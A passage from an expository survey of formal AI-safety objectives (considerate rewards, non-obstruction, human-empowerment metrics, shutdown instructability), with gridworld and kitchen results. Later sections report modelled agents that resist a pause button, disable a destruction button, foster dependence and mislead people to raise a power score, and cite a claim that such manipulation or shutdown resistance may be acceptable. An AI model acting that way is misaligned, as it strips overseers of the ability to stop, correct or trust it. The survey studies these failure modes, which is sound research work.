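Their main test, Craft-World, is a gridworld modelled on the game Minecraft. Two actors each have to make a box, which takes wood, a hammer, and access to a factory that opens only with a key. There is one key, and an actor can put it down in only two places. If the first actor walks out with the key instead of leaving it in one of them, the second can't make a box. The first actor can also carry spare wood and a spare hammer to the factory for the second. Each step has a penalty of 1, and leaving the extra wood has a further penalty of 12.

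The researchers trained the first actor with the expected-value reward while raising α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At α₂ = 0, it left with the key. At low values above 0, it returned the key on its way out, losing little or no reward. At higher values, it put the key near the door where the second actor would come in and carried the extra materials to the factory. The two actors' combined reward was highest at an intermediate α₂, because the largest sacrifices lowered the first actor's reward by more than they raised the second's.

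In another version, both actors worked at the same time. The second actor followed a fixed routine, and at every step the first received its own reward plus α₂ times the second's. This version had no spare materials, and an actor that never got the key lost 100.

| α₂ | What the first actor does | First actor's reward | Second actor's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
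| From about 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Both thresholds follow from the table. Returning the key leaves the first actor 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the second actor go first leaves the first 8 worse off and the second 8 better off, so it is worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1. A very small amount of caring therefore produced most of the benefit to others. That result depends on the size of the penalty for being locked out, which the researchers chose.

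A mail-room experiment deals more directly with access. The agent has to collect a package and then leave the mail-room key in one of three places. Five other actors may need the key later, but not all of them can enter every room. Here the added reward is α₂ times the proportion of those actors who could still collect a package.

At α₂ = 1 the agent left the key in the nearest room, which 40% of the others could enter. At α₂ = 5 it chose a room open to 80%, and at α₂ = 25 it walked to the common area, which was open to everyone. Only one actor, E, needed the key to be in the common area. E's access was worth 25 × 0.2 = 5 steps to the agent at α₂ = 25, but only 1 step at α₂ = 5, which wasn't enough to justify the walk. An agent that weighs average access can therefore exclude the person who is hardest to accommodate, even when it knows that person exists.

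In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) compared the expected-value reward with one based on Krakovna's future tasks but without her reference agent. With the second reward, the agent considered the same future tasks but assumed that it would carry them out itself. The setting was a shared kitchen, and they counted how many extra steps the next cook needed.

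In two of the four tasks, the methods did equally well. Both agents closed the fridge so that the next cook's ingredients wouldn't spoil, and both switched on the oven for someone who was going to bake. This is what Turner's argument from overlapping abilities would lead us to expect. The other two tasks involved cooks whose abilities differed from the agent's:

- A tall agent that planned for its own return put the salt on the top shelf, and the next, shorter cook needed an extra step to get it. The considerate agent put the salt within reach.
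- The next cook had a peanut allergy. The agent that planned for itself spent one step cleaning the kitchen, which would have been enough for itself, and the next cook couldn't cook at all. The considerate agent spent two steps disinfecting it.

This is direct evidence that an agent that protects its own abilities can leave other people with nothing. But the environments were tiny, and in these kitchen tests the agent knew for certain what the next cook needed.

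### People who want different things

Separate coefficients allow an agent to give some people more weight than others. In another of the gridworlds, the agent, Alice and Bob each want to reach an exit, and each step reduces the walker's reward by 1. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and her reward falls by 20 whenever anyone walks through it. The agent gives Bob's reward the same weight as its own. If it gives Alice's reward no weight, it crosses the garden. If it gives her reward a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 of its own reward to build a fence that keeps Bob out too, so he has to take the longer path.

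The fence is worth 50 because keeping Bob out saves Alice 20, which the agent counts as 200. At a weight of 1, the same saving would count as only 20. Protecting what Alice has therefore reduces what Bob can do, by an amount that depends on the weight the designer chose.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) extended the method to people with differing values in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*. They argue that an agent should pursue its goals in a way that contributes to the welfare of the whole group, and should try to preserve other people's agency where that serves the group. One example is a robot chef in a student residence that cleans up after itself, doesn't finish the milk if others may need it, and keeps allergens away from other people's food.

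They propose treating subgroups as the actors, each with its own possible value functions and coefficient. A vote could combine the members' value functions into one for the subgroup. They suggest balancing the subgroups with the generalized Gini rule, which gives more weight to those with lower expected returns. In the stepladder example, if the worse-off person gets two thirds of the weight, the hall scores −23.3 and the landing −22, so the agent chooses the landing. With a weight of only 55%, the hall scores −21, so the agent chooses the hall.

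The 2024 paper reports no new experiments with these rules. It also states that it doesn't settle how to define alignment with many people's values.

### Non-obstruction

Turner, whose AUP penalty measures the agent's abilities, also proposed a condition that measures people's. He calls an AI non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if switching it on leaves people no less able to achieve any goal in that set:

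for every goal P in S: V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

V_P is the payoff a person can expect if they pursue P. It depends on pol(P), the policy the person would actually follow in pursuing P, and on what the AI would actually do. An opportunity doesn't count if the person would be too slow or too confused to use it.

The condition applies to each goal separately, so a large gain on one can't make up for a loss on another. In the stepladder example, leaving the ladder in the hall would obstruct Ben and leaving it on the landing would obstruct Ann. Only putting it back in the cupboard would obstruct neither.

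Turner illustrates the condition with a small game. If the AI is off, a person chooses between two outcomes, donuts and dogs. If the AI is on, it makes the choice, and it can also choose pancakes, which the person could never reach alone. The game's structure is Turner's, but the payoffs below, for three goals the person might have, are invented.

| What happens | Prefers pancakes | Prefers donuts | Prefers dogs |
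|---|---|---|---|
| AI off, the person chooses | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| AI always chooses pancakes | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| AI always chooses donuts | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| AI always chooses dogs | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| AI asks first and complies | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every fixed choice obstructs at least one goal. Always choosing donuts does the least damage, since someone who prefers pancakes would have had to settle for donuts anyway, but it still leaves the person who prefers dogs 8 points worse off. In the last row, the outcome depends on what the person wants, and nobody does worse than they would with the AI off. Turner argues more generally that we don't know our own goals well enough to program one into an AI, so we should want an AI that leaves many possible goals achievable.

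In the example of the box in the cellar, non-obstruction depends on whether the robot will help. If the robot fetches the box on only 60% of requests, the people have a 0.6 chance of getting it onto the table, the shelf or the floor, compared with 1 when the robot is off, so the robot is obstructive. The robot is not obstructive if it always complies at once.

The condition also depends on the affected people's abilities. Locking a clinic's staff out of their records obstructs a receptionist, but might not obstruct a database administrator who has a spare copy. Turner remarks that if people were vastly more intelligent than an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, switching it on might hardly affect them.

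Manipulation can also count as obstruction. Suppose someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up buying blue ones no matter what they wanted at the start. They are probably worse off under most of the preferences they might have had, even though they made the purchase themselves.

Non-obstruction allows some irreversible changes. Every irreversible change rules out some goal, but S need not contain every conceivable goal, and Turner would leave out silly ones such as "no AI is ever switched on". He also suggests measuring over a limited period, such as a year, and allowing a small margin for trivial losses.

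### Objections to non-obstruction

One critic pointed out that the condition can require an AI to keep quiet. Suppose people are unsure whether they want P or Q, and the two look alike to them. Their present plan achieves 100% of what is possible for Q but only 40% for P. The AI knows of another plan that would achieve 99% for Q and, say, 95% for P. People who heard about it would sensibly switch. But their result for Q would then be 99%, lower than the 100% they would have achieved with the AI off, so the AI would violate the condition by telling them and satisfy it by saying nothing.

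The critic first proposed comparing the AI with people who already have all of its knowledge, but gave this up because it assumes that people perform better than they do. An AI could then take actions that turn out well only if people meet that standard, and the condition would offer no protection when they didn't.

A related objection is that, without the AI, people might become very good at reshaping the world but aim at the wrong target, such as the critic's example of a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. If that goal is in S, a non-obstructive AI has to preserve the high value people would have reached on it, even if they would later regret the result. An AI also counts as non-obstructive if it gains 1 on a single goal and nothing on the rest, but not if it loses 1 on a single goal and gains 10 on all the others.

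Turner replied that he had offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what we want from corrigibility, not as a rule for an AI to follow. He agreed that it only requires an AI to beat a baseline, and that an AI that broadly empowers people would be better. But he doubted that people's abilities without the AI would be so lopsided. The critic later reported that the two had agreed there was a problem and that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. For example, an AI that only has to preserve 98% of the value for each goal can reveal the plan that achieves 99% for Q.

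That seems a reasonable fix for one AI, but the losses can accumulate if each new AI is compared with the world the last one left. If 35 AIs in succession each cause the full 2% loss, people keep only about 49% of what they could originally achieve.

This makes the choice of the "off" comparison important. Turner himself raised the case in which people who don't switch on one AI would instead switch on another that destroys the world. Almost any AI is non-obstructive by that comparison. He also described a series of AIs that each maximize ad clicks and leave people slightly less able to pursue other goals. A weak but well-meaning AI that arrives after them may barely help, yet it counts as non-obstructive because people have already lost so much. He proposed comparing with an earlier state instead, such as the early 21st century.

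The critic had already told another reader that it is fairly clear what it means for one particular system to be off, but hard to define a world in which no powerful system ever appears. The critic argued that anyone who wants AI to do better than some moderate standard should state that standard directly. A fixed date also has the same problem as the starting-state baseline in the sushi world, because the AI can fail because of losses that somebody else caused.

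### When the model of people is wrong

Both approaches require a model of what people may want and what they will be able to do. Turner accepts that nobody can work out pol(P) in practice, which matters less for an idea he uses only for analysis. An agent that learns from the considerate reward needs actual numbers. Alamdari and colleagues did not try to obtain a realistic set of value functions, though they suggest that observation, simulation or crowdsourcing might supply one. They warn that an inaccurate set can lead an agent to neglect or harm people.

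An agent can go wrong by leaving someone out. If the clinic's agent has value functions for the receptionist and the doctors but none for the patients, it receives no penalty for losing a patient's file unless the staff's values also fall. The scale of the numbers can also be wrong. Alice loses 20 when someone crosses her garden and Bob loses 1 per step, but the method doesn't establish that 20 of Alice's units matter as much as 20 of Bob's.

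The agent may also misjudge what people know. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies changes that an agent causes in people's knowledge or beliefs. For example, if an agent changes an account's password and nobody tells the owner, the account is intact but the owner can't get into it. In the paper's kitchen experiments, a person can't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The paper compares a robot that takes this into account with one that uses the considerate reward but assumes the person sees everything.

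The mistaken robot knocked over a wet-floor sign because it assumed the person would know the floor was wet anyway. The person slipped and lost 10. The robot also left a cupboard open, and the person unknowingly ate expired food from it and lost 8. The better-informed robot walked round the sign and closed the cupboard, and the person lost nothing.

In the cupboard case, the better-informed robot protected the person by keeping them ignorant of the food. The considerate reward has no separate penalty for false beliefs or missing information, so the agent earns more by concealing information whenever it expects people to respond badly to it. As with non-obstruction, protecting people's prospects can conflict with informing them.

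Klassen and colleagues suggest that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, might one day supply the value functions. For their own experiments, they wrote the possible human policies by hand. Even if an agent could infer people's goals, it would still have to predict how they will cope. Turner gave the example of an AI that gives people a lot of money and switches itself off, which should help them whether they pursue a goal or its opposite. His critic replied that the money would make matters worse if those people's software had a hidden bug that made it pursue the opposite of what they intend.

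Overestimating what people can do can be worse than underestimating it. If the kitchen agent wrongly assumes that the next cook has an allergy, it wastes one step on disinfecting, but if it wrongly assumes that there is no allergy, the cook can't cook at all. This favours cautious assumptions, although the worst-case reward is so cautious that one very unlikely value function can determine everything the agent does.

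Sometimes the agent can avoid doing harm without an accurate model of the person. In another of the 2023 experiments, the robot didn't know that the person would look for the dishes in only one cupboard and then give up. A robot with no considerate reward moved the dishes to save time, and the person never found them. The considerate robot spent four extra steps putting everything back in its original place, so its mistake about the person did no harm.

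## The case for making human power the agent's objective

The considerate robot in the kitchen had its own job, and its concern for the next person only changed how it did that job. A stronger proposal makes people's power the agent's objective. An agent with this objective would avoid taking away anyone's means of putting things right and would also look for ways to add to them.

One argument for the proposal is that obeying people's wishes may not protect them. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI system built to satisfy human intentions will also come to shape them, and that reducing people's control over their lives eventually becomes the simplest way to satisfy those intentions. In simulations of people taking recommendations from truthful, non-coercive systems, the systems could change people's goals drastically even when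 the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The paper concludes that an AI should preserve human agency as a separate objective rather than assume that obedience will preserve it.

### Measuring power in bits

An agent can pursue people's power only if it can measure it. Empowerment measures how much a person's choices determine what happens next:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

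A is the person's action, or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state a fixed number of steps later. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the action reveals about the later state. The maximum is over p(a), the probabilities with which the person might choose each action. Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity, because it is the most information that a sender (here, the person) can get through a noisy line (here, the world).

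If nothing happens by chance, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the person can bring about. Suppose a tenant has four radiators, each with a valve she can open or shut, so she can produce 2⁴ = 16 heating patterns. An agent told to save energy disconnects the valves and gives her a panel with presets for two of the 16 patterns. Her empowerment falls from log₂ 16 = 4 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

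Only the agent can reconnect the valves. If it always does so when she asks, she can still bring about all 16 patterns by asking first, and her empowerment stays at 4 bits. Whether she has lost three bits or none depends on whether the agent's help counts as her own ability. If reconnection works only 60% of the time and she otherwise has to use a preset, her empowerment is about 2.7 bits. (The maximum comes from choosing among the 14 patterns that the presets lack, which gives 0.6 × log₂ 14 + 0.4 × 1.)

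Empowerment measures control, not access. If the agent ran through all 16 patterns on a fixed schedule, the tenant would experience every one but have zero empowerment.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Polani discussed using it to replace the three laws of robotics, for a robot that serves one person. Exact values are hard to compute, so *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), by Yuqing Du and colleagues, instead measures how widely the final states vary when a person acts at random. Someone who acts at random asks for help only by accident, so an undo that the agent performs on request adds little to this score.

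### Power over many possible goals

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham wanted a measure with a clearer link to what people might want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

Each g is a possible goal, a set of states the person might like to reach. V(g) is the probability they would reach it if they tried, and the sum covers all possible goals. The agent neither knows nor guesses which goal the person has. Because V(g) can't exceed 1, a person with extravagant desires can't dominate the total.

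If each heating pattern is one possible goal, the tenant has 4 bits of power with her valves and 1 bit with the presets, as before. The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. Heitzig and Potham set ζ at 2, which favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. If the tenant knows she can ask for her valves back and reconnection works 60% of the time, her power is log₂(14 × 0.6² + 2) ≈ 2.8 bits.

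That calculation assumes that she knows to ask. V(g) depends on what the person would actually do, and Heitzig and Potham model this in three parts:

- With some probability, the person follows habit. Otherwise they tend towards better actions without always finding the best one, and a parameter β sets how reliably they do so.
- The person has beliefs about how other people will behave, and these beliefs reflect social norms. If most drivers expect others to keep right, an agent that drives on the left causes collisions and costs people power.
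- The person expects the worst from the agent, within whatever limits it has bound itself to.

The third assumption is meant to give the agent a reason to make promises, not to be realistic. Suppose an agent can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them. If the agent just does A, the person's power is log₂ 1 = 0. If it offers two buttons, labels them and commits to the labels, a fully rational person gets the task they want and has 1 bit of power. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled but plans to do A for one and B for the other, the person can only guess, and their power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit.

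The agent's help therefore counts as human power only if the agent will actually give it and the person can be expected to use it. Although the person plans for the worst, V(g) is calculated using the agent's actual policy. An undo function adds little to the tenant's power if nobody has told her about it, even if the agent would run it immediately.

The same model limits how many options an agent should offer. When each option leads to a different goal, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For someone with β = 3, that is about 19 options, worth 2.4 bits. A hundred options would be worth only 1.5 bits because the person would pick the wrong one so often. An agent that maximised channel capacity would instead offer as many options as it could.

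### Inequality, risk and soft maximisation

An agent that affects several people needs one number for all of them. Let X be 2 to the power W, which is roughly the number of goals a person can reliably attain. At each step, Heitzig and Potham give the agent the reward

U = −(Σ 1/X)^η

where the sum covers everyone affected. An extra option adds more to the reward when it goes to someone who has few. If two people each have the same large number of options, taking one option from the first is worthwhile only if the second gains at least two. If the second person already had twice as many, they would have to gain at least five.

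The formula also protects a person's last choice. When two people each have two options, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them drops to a single option, that person alone contributes 1, so no number of extra options for the other can make up for the loss.

The exponent η, which Heitzig and Potham set slightly above 1, makes the agent prefer power that is spread evenly over time. Although the agent discounts future rewards, this preference keeps it from sacrificing all of people's later options to expand their present ones.

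The agent maximises softly, meaning it usually picks the best action but sometimes picks others. In the paper's experiment, an action with half the expected long-term loss of another was 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be chosen. The agent is designed this way because the formula may leave out something important about power, and an agent that pushed the score as high as possible might ruin whatever the formula omits. The paper acknowledges that soft maximising is also dangerous, because if an available action would destroy the world, the agent has a nonzero chance of taking it.

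Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a gridworld with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door stood between the human and part of the grid, and only the robot could use the key. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, so every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

The robot became helpful without anyone giving it a goal to help with, as the theory predicts. But its world had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test the weighting between people, and the robot had no earlier damage to undo.

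### The axiomatic version

Several of the formulas in the 2025 paper were chosen partly for convenience. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of them from axioms, conditions that any acceptable measure should meet. For example, adding a goal that a person can't reach should leave their power unchanged. Power over two unrelated parts of life should add up, so a tenant with 4 bits of control over her heating and 3 bits over her lighting has 7 bits. Adding an all-powerful person to the population should leave the total unchanged, so that one person's enormous power can't hide everyone else's lack of it.

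Together with some standard conditions from welfare economics, these lead to the same formula for one person's power, which the new paper writes as I, and to this one for a population:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

The parameter ξ sets how much extra weight the least powerful get. The paper proves that no gain to k others who started at 1 bit can offset reducing one person from 1 bit to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person can offset the loss, but gains to two others could outweigh it if each rose above 2 bits. With ξ at 3, it would take at least eight others.

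The paper contains no experiments, but it derives how such an agent would behave in small worlds with one human. For example, suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and discounts each step of waiting by a factor of 0.99. Their discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if the agent obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the agent asks once. (The 2025 paper's answer was twice, because its calculation didn't discount the first round of questions.) The agent does eventually obey, because a permanent refusal would remove the option altogether.

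The paper also proves that, if the person is perfectly rational, the agent does best by publicly committing to what it was going to do anyway. This version gives no formal analysis for other predictions, such as that the agent would usually share resources equally.

Heitzig and Potham mention a weaker use of the same measure. An agent could serve its user in any way that didn't reduce long-term human power below what people would have if their power stayed at its present level. The agent wouldn't have to increase that power.

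### What happens to a bystander

Most earlier work on assistance through empowerment involved one agent and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant doesn't serve. They say that an assistant disempowers a bystander if

D = J(reference) − J(assistant) > 0

J is the bystander's empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps discounted. Empowerment is measured as the mutual information between the bystander's actions and later states under the policies everyone follows, without maximising over possible ways of acting. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random.

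The tests used 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach their current goal. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and counted those in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

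| What the assistant can do | It maximises the user's empowerment | It pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant did this damage in several ways. In one layout it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another it froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

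Freezing was far more common when the assistant pursued the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant calculated the user's future as if the bystander would move at random, so it allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them. Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always increase the harm, since an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

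The percentages depend heavily on which assistant is used for comparison. In one layout, the bystander began boxed into a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. The layout counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but an assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander just as stuck. The procedure that generated the layouts also searched for places where boxes could trap the user, so the layouts weren't a neutral sample of shared spaces.

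J is defined to depend on what the assistant will actually do. But the procedure for estimating empowerment tried each of the bystander's possible first moves and then had everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the rest of a three-step window. If the assistant planned to move a box back as soon as the bystander approached, the estimate would not include the effect of that plan. The estimate reflects help or obstruction only after it has changed the state of the grid.

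Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, and in 106 of them an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106, the user reached fewer goals under the joint objective and the bystander reached more.

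### Adding up power when people's options conflict

A sum with equal weights is only one way to combine people's power, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose Ann and Ben share a workshop where Ann could make 16 different things and Ben could make 2. An agent moves tools from Ann's bench to Ben's, after which she can make 2 things and he can make 64. The agent can now leave the tools there, return a few, divide them evenly, or undo the move exactly.

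| | Ann's options | Ben's options | Sum of bits | P with ξ = 1 | Bits of the worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the tools | 2 | 64 | **7.0** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Return a few | 6 | 16 | 6.6 | **2.1** | 2.6 |
| Divide evenly | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.0 | **3.0** |
| Undo exactly | 16 | 2 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximises the sum leaves Ann with almost nothing, because Ben gains more bits than she loses. Under this rule, taking away a person's last choice lowers the sum by 1 bit, which doubling Ben's options from 64 to 128 would offset. With Heitzig and Potham's P, the agent returns a few tools to Ann. If it considers only the worse-off person, as with the worst-off-actor reward, it divides the tools evenly. It also divides them evenly under P if ξ is raised from 1 to 2.

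None of these rules leads the agent to undo what it did. An agent that served Ann alone would undo it, and Ben would lose 62 options. The totals depend only on what people can do from now on, not on who had the tools before, who owned them, or whose mistake moved them. Someone who thinks Ann has a right to get her tools back needs a further principle to justify that right.

A strong aversion to inequality doesn't guarantee equal shares either. Heitzig and Potham consider a resource to be split between two people, where a share m gives its owner m² bits of power. An equal split gives each person 0.25 bits, while giving everything to one person produces 1 bit and 0 bits. With ξ at 1, their agent gives everything to one person, because half of the resource provides only a quarter of the power that all of it does. If power rises in proportion to the share, or more slowly, the agent divides the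 resource equally.

### Objections and replies

Counting options ignores which ones matter. If the tenant only ever used the two presets, losing the other 14 patterns may not bother her, yet the measure falls by three bits. It would fall by the same amount if one of the 14 was the only pattern that kept her baby's room warm. The result also depends on how finely the goals are divided. If each shade of paint is a separate goal and "see a doctor" is only one, an agent could offset the loss of medical care by offering more shades of paint.

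Heitzig and Potham reply that people's real goals change and are hard to infer, and that an agent that guesses them wrongly can confidently do harm. In the 2026 paper they accept that the choice of goals can distort the measure or open it to manipulation. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal so that nobody has to draw up a list, but a detailed description of paint would still produce more goals than a coarse description of health. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, and updating those weights as the agent learns. That seems the better answer, although it brings back some of the guessing that the approach was meant to avoid, and it could give little weight to goals that are unlikely but important, such as reaching a fire exit.

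People may also choose to give up options, such as by deleting an old account or signing a long contract. An agent that protects their power has a reason to hinder them. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, an agent can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person has about 100 options and the agent uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the agent hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any given step is below roughly one in a million.

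Many people would approve of that refusal. But the calculation distinguishes a passing impulse from a considered decision only by the probability that the person will act on it. The permitted probability also falls with the square of the number of options the person has, so the agent is more protective of people who have more to lose. The confirmation result is somewhat reassuring for less drastic choices, because the agent asks and then obeys.

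The most serious objection for recoverability is that an agent could encourage dependence. Once its help counts as human power, a tenant who must ask for every change can score the same 4 bits as one who has her own valves. An agent that has become indispensable also has a reason to resist interruption. In the 2026 paper's model of a pause button, the agent leaves the button working roughly when

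p × γ × d < 1

where p is the chance per step that the person will press it, γ is the agent's discount factor, and d is the number of bits the person loses while the agent is paused. With γ at 0.99, someone who would lose 10 bits keeps the button if p is below about 10%. Someone who would lose 50 bits keeps it only if p is below about 2%. The more people rely on the agent, the less freely it lets them stop it. In most versions of the model it also disables a second button that would destroy it.

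Heitzig and Potham propose that the agent should plan as if it might stop working at any step. Suppose it assumes a 2% chance of failing permanently at each step. The chance that it will still be there to reconnect the tenant's valves after 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, and her power at that point is log₂(14 × 0.36² + 2) ≈ 1.9 bits. A tenant with her own valves would still have 4 bits. The agent now has a strong reason to leave the valves connected, or at least to show her how to reconnect them. Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the agent allow for the possibility that it will become corrupted and start working to reduce people's power. Neither paper reports a test of these changes, but planning for permanent failure directly addresses the gap between what an agent can restore and what people can restore without it.

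The objective can also reward deception. In another of the 2025 examples, two people can each cooperate or defect. If their beliefs about each other are correct, one cooperates and the other defects, and their chances of success are 1/3 and 1. If the agent makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a chance of 3/4. The second result is more equal and scores higher, so the agent misleads them. A penalty on the gap between what people expect of each other and what they will do might prevent this.

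Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that manipulation or resistance to shutdown is undesirable, since the agent does these things only when they increase total human power. This argument depends on how well the agent's measure captures human power. They propose maximising the measure only softly because they think it almost certainly leaves out some important aspects of power. One of these may be a person's ability to stop an agent whose measure is wrong.

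## The case for preserving people's ability to notice, stop and correct

Any of the measures described so far can contain a mistake. A designer may leave the patients out of the clinic agent's value functions, or define so many goals about paint that they outweigh access to a doctor. The agent will keep acting on such a mistake unless people can notice it and correct the agent, which would let them limit the damage even though nobody foresaw it. Some researchers therefore argue that safety should protect human oversight before anything else.

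### Stopping, changing and repairing

Suppose the clinic's agent has been filing test results under the wrong patients. The manager may be able to stop the agent, or change it so that it files correctly from now on. Someone may also be able to repair its past mistakes by moving the results to the right files. People often call all three "correction", but being able to do one doesn't guarantee being able to do the others.

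Stopping the agent can even make repair harder. In the earlier example of the reorganised records, the staff have an H of 0.90 with an agent that complies with every request, but only 0.13 once they switch it off.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) starts from an influential definition of corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems. These criteria cover stopping and changing the system, but they don't require it to repair other things, such as a patient's file.

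Much of the formal work focuses on stopping an agent, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. Changing an agent raises a separate problem, because one that has only partly learned its goal often has a reason to resist further training that would make it pursue something else. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts changes. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if the agent could also prevent updates at no cost, then picks the action with the highest prediction without planning further ahead. It gains nothing by actually preventing an update, because the predictions already assume that no update happens. Hudson reports that the method produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and in language models given it in their prompt.

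### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user. The user then makes a request, H, where H = 0 means "shut down". The chatbot decides whether to obey. S is the result, and S = 0 means that the chatbot and any subagents it created have shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the user, with 0 as neutral.

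They define three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with certainty. The "do" means that this must hold even for requests the human would never in fact have made.
- Vigilance: if E[U | o] < E[U with S = 0 | o], then H = 0. Here o is everything the human can observe. The human must request shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. Both expectations use the agent's actual behaviour, whatever the human believes about it.
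- Caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off than the neutral level.

An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, is cautious, and ensures that the human is vigilant. Without the caution condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant human has no reason to stop an agent if stopping it would be a disaster.

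Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent never has a negative expected value for the human. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall expected value is therefore at least that of always stopping, which is 0 or more under the caution condition.

Their other main theorem concerns autonomy, meaning whether people would still be in control if they changed their minds. It uses a version of Turner's non-obstruction condition, which compares what people can achieve with the AI on and off. An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it remains non-obstructive under every change in the human's goals and behaviour that doesn't make the human less vigilant. The theorem doesn't require caution, so an agent that people can't safely switch off may still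 count as non-obstructive.

The theorem also shows what people lose if an agent merely guesses correctly when to stop. Suppose the chatbot manipulates the user into making the wrong request, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user asks. It shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user comes to want simply to be obeyed, the outcome is worth −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down.

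Shutdown instructability still allows some manipulation. In one example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human wouldn't stop it, because the overall effect is good.

### A switch that nobody has a reason to use

A hypothetical case shows why obedience is not enough. Every night, a clinic's AI agent merges duplicate patient files. A good night is worth 10. On a bad night, a fault makes the agent merge different people's files, which is worth -50. The manager can always switch the agent off for the night, which is worth 0. The agent can tell in advance whether a night will be bad, but nobody has asked it to inform the manager, who assumes that bad nights are very rare.

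| Chance of a bad night | She hears nothing and leaves it on | She switches it off every night | It warns her and she switches it off on bad nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 30% | −8 | 0 | 7 |

When 30% of nights are bad, the agent is obedient and cautious, but the manager isn't vigilant. She doesn't know that leaving the agent on loses 8 a night on average. Without warnings, she could be vigilant by switching it off every night, but then the agent would be useless to her. A warning improves the result by 15 a night, even though the switch is the same with or without it.

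When only 10% of nights are bad, she counts as vigilant even though she hears nothing, because leaving the agent on is worth 4 on average. On those bad nights the agent still merges strangers' files, and she has no reason to use the switch, though it works. Vigilance in this sense protects her average result but doesn't require that she be told about each fault.

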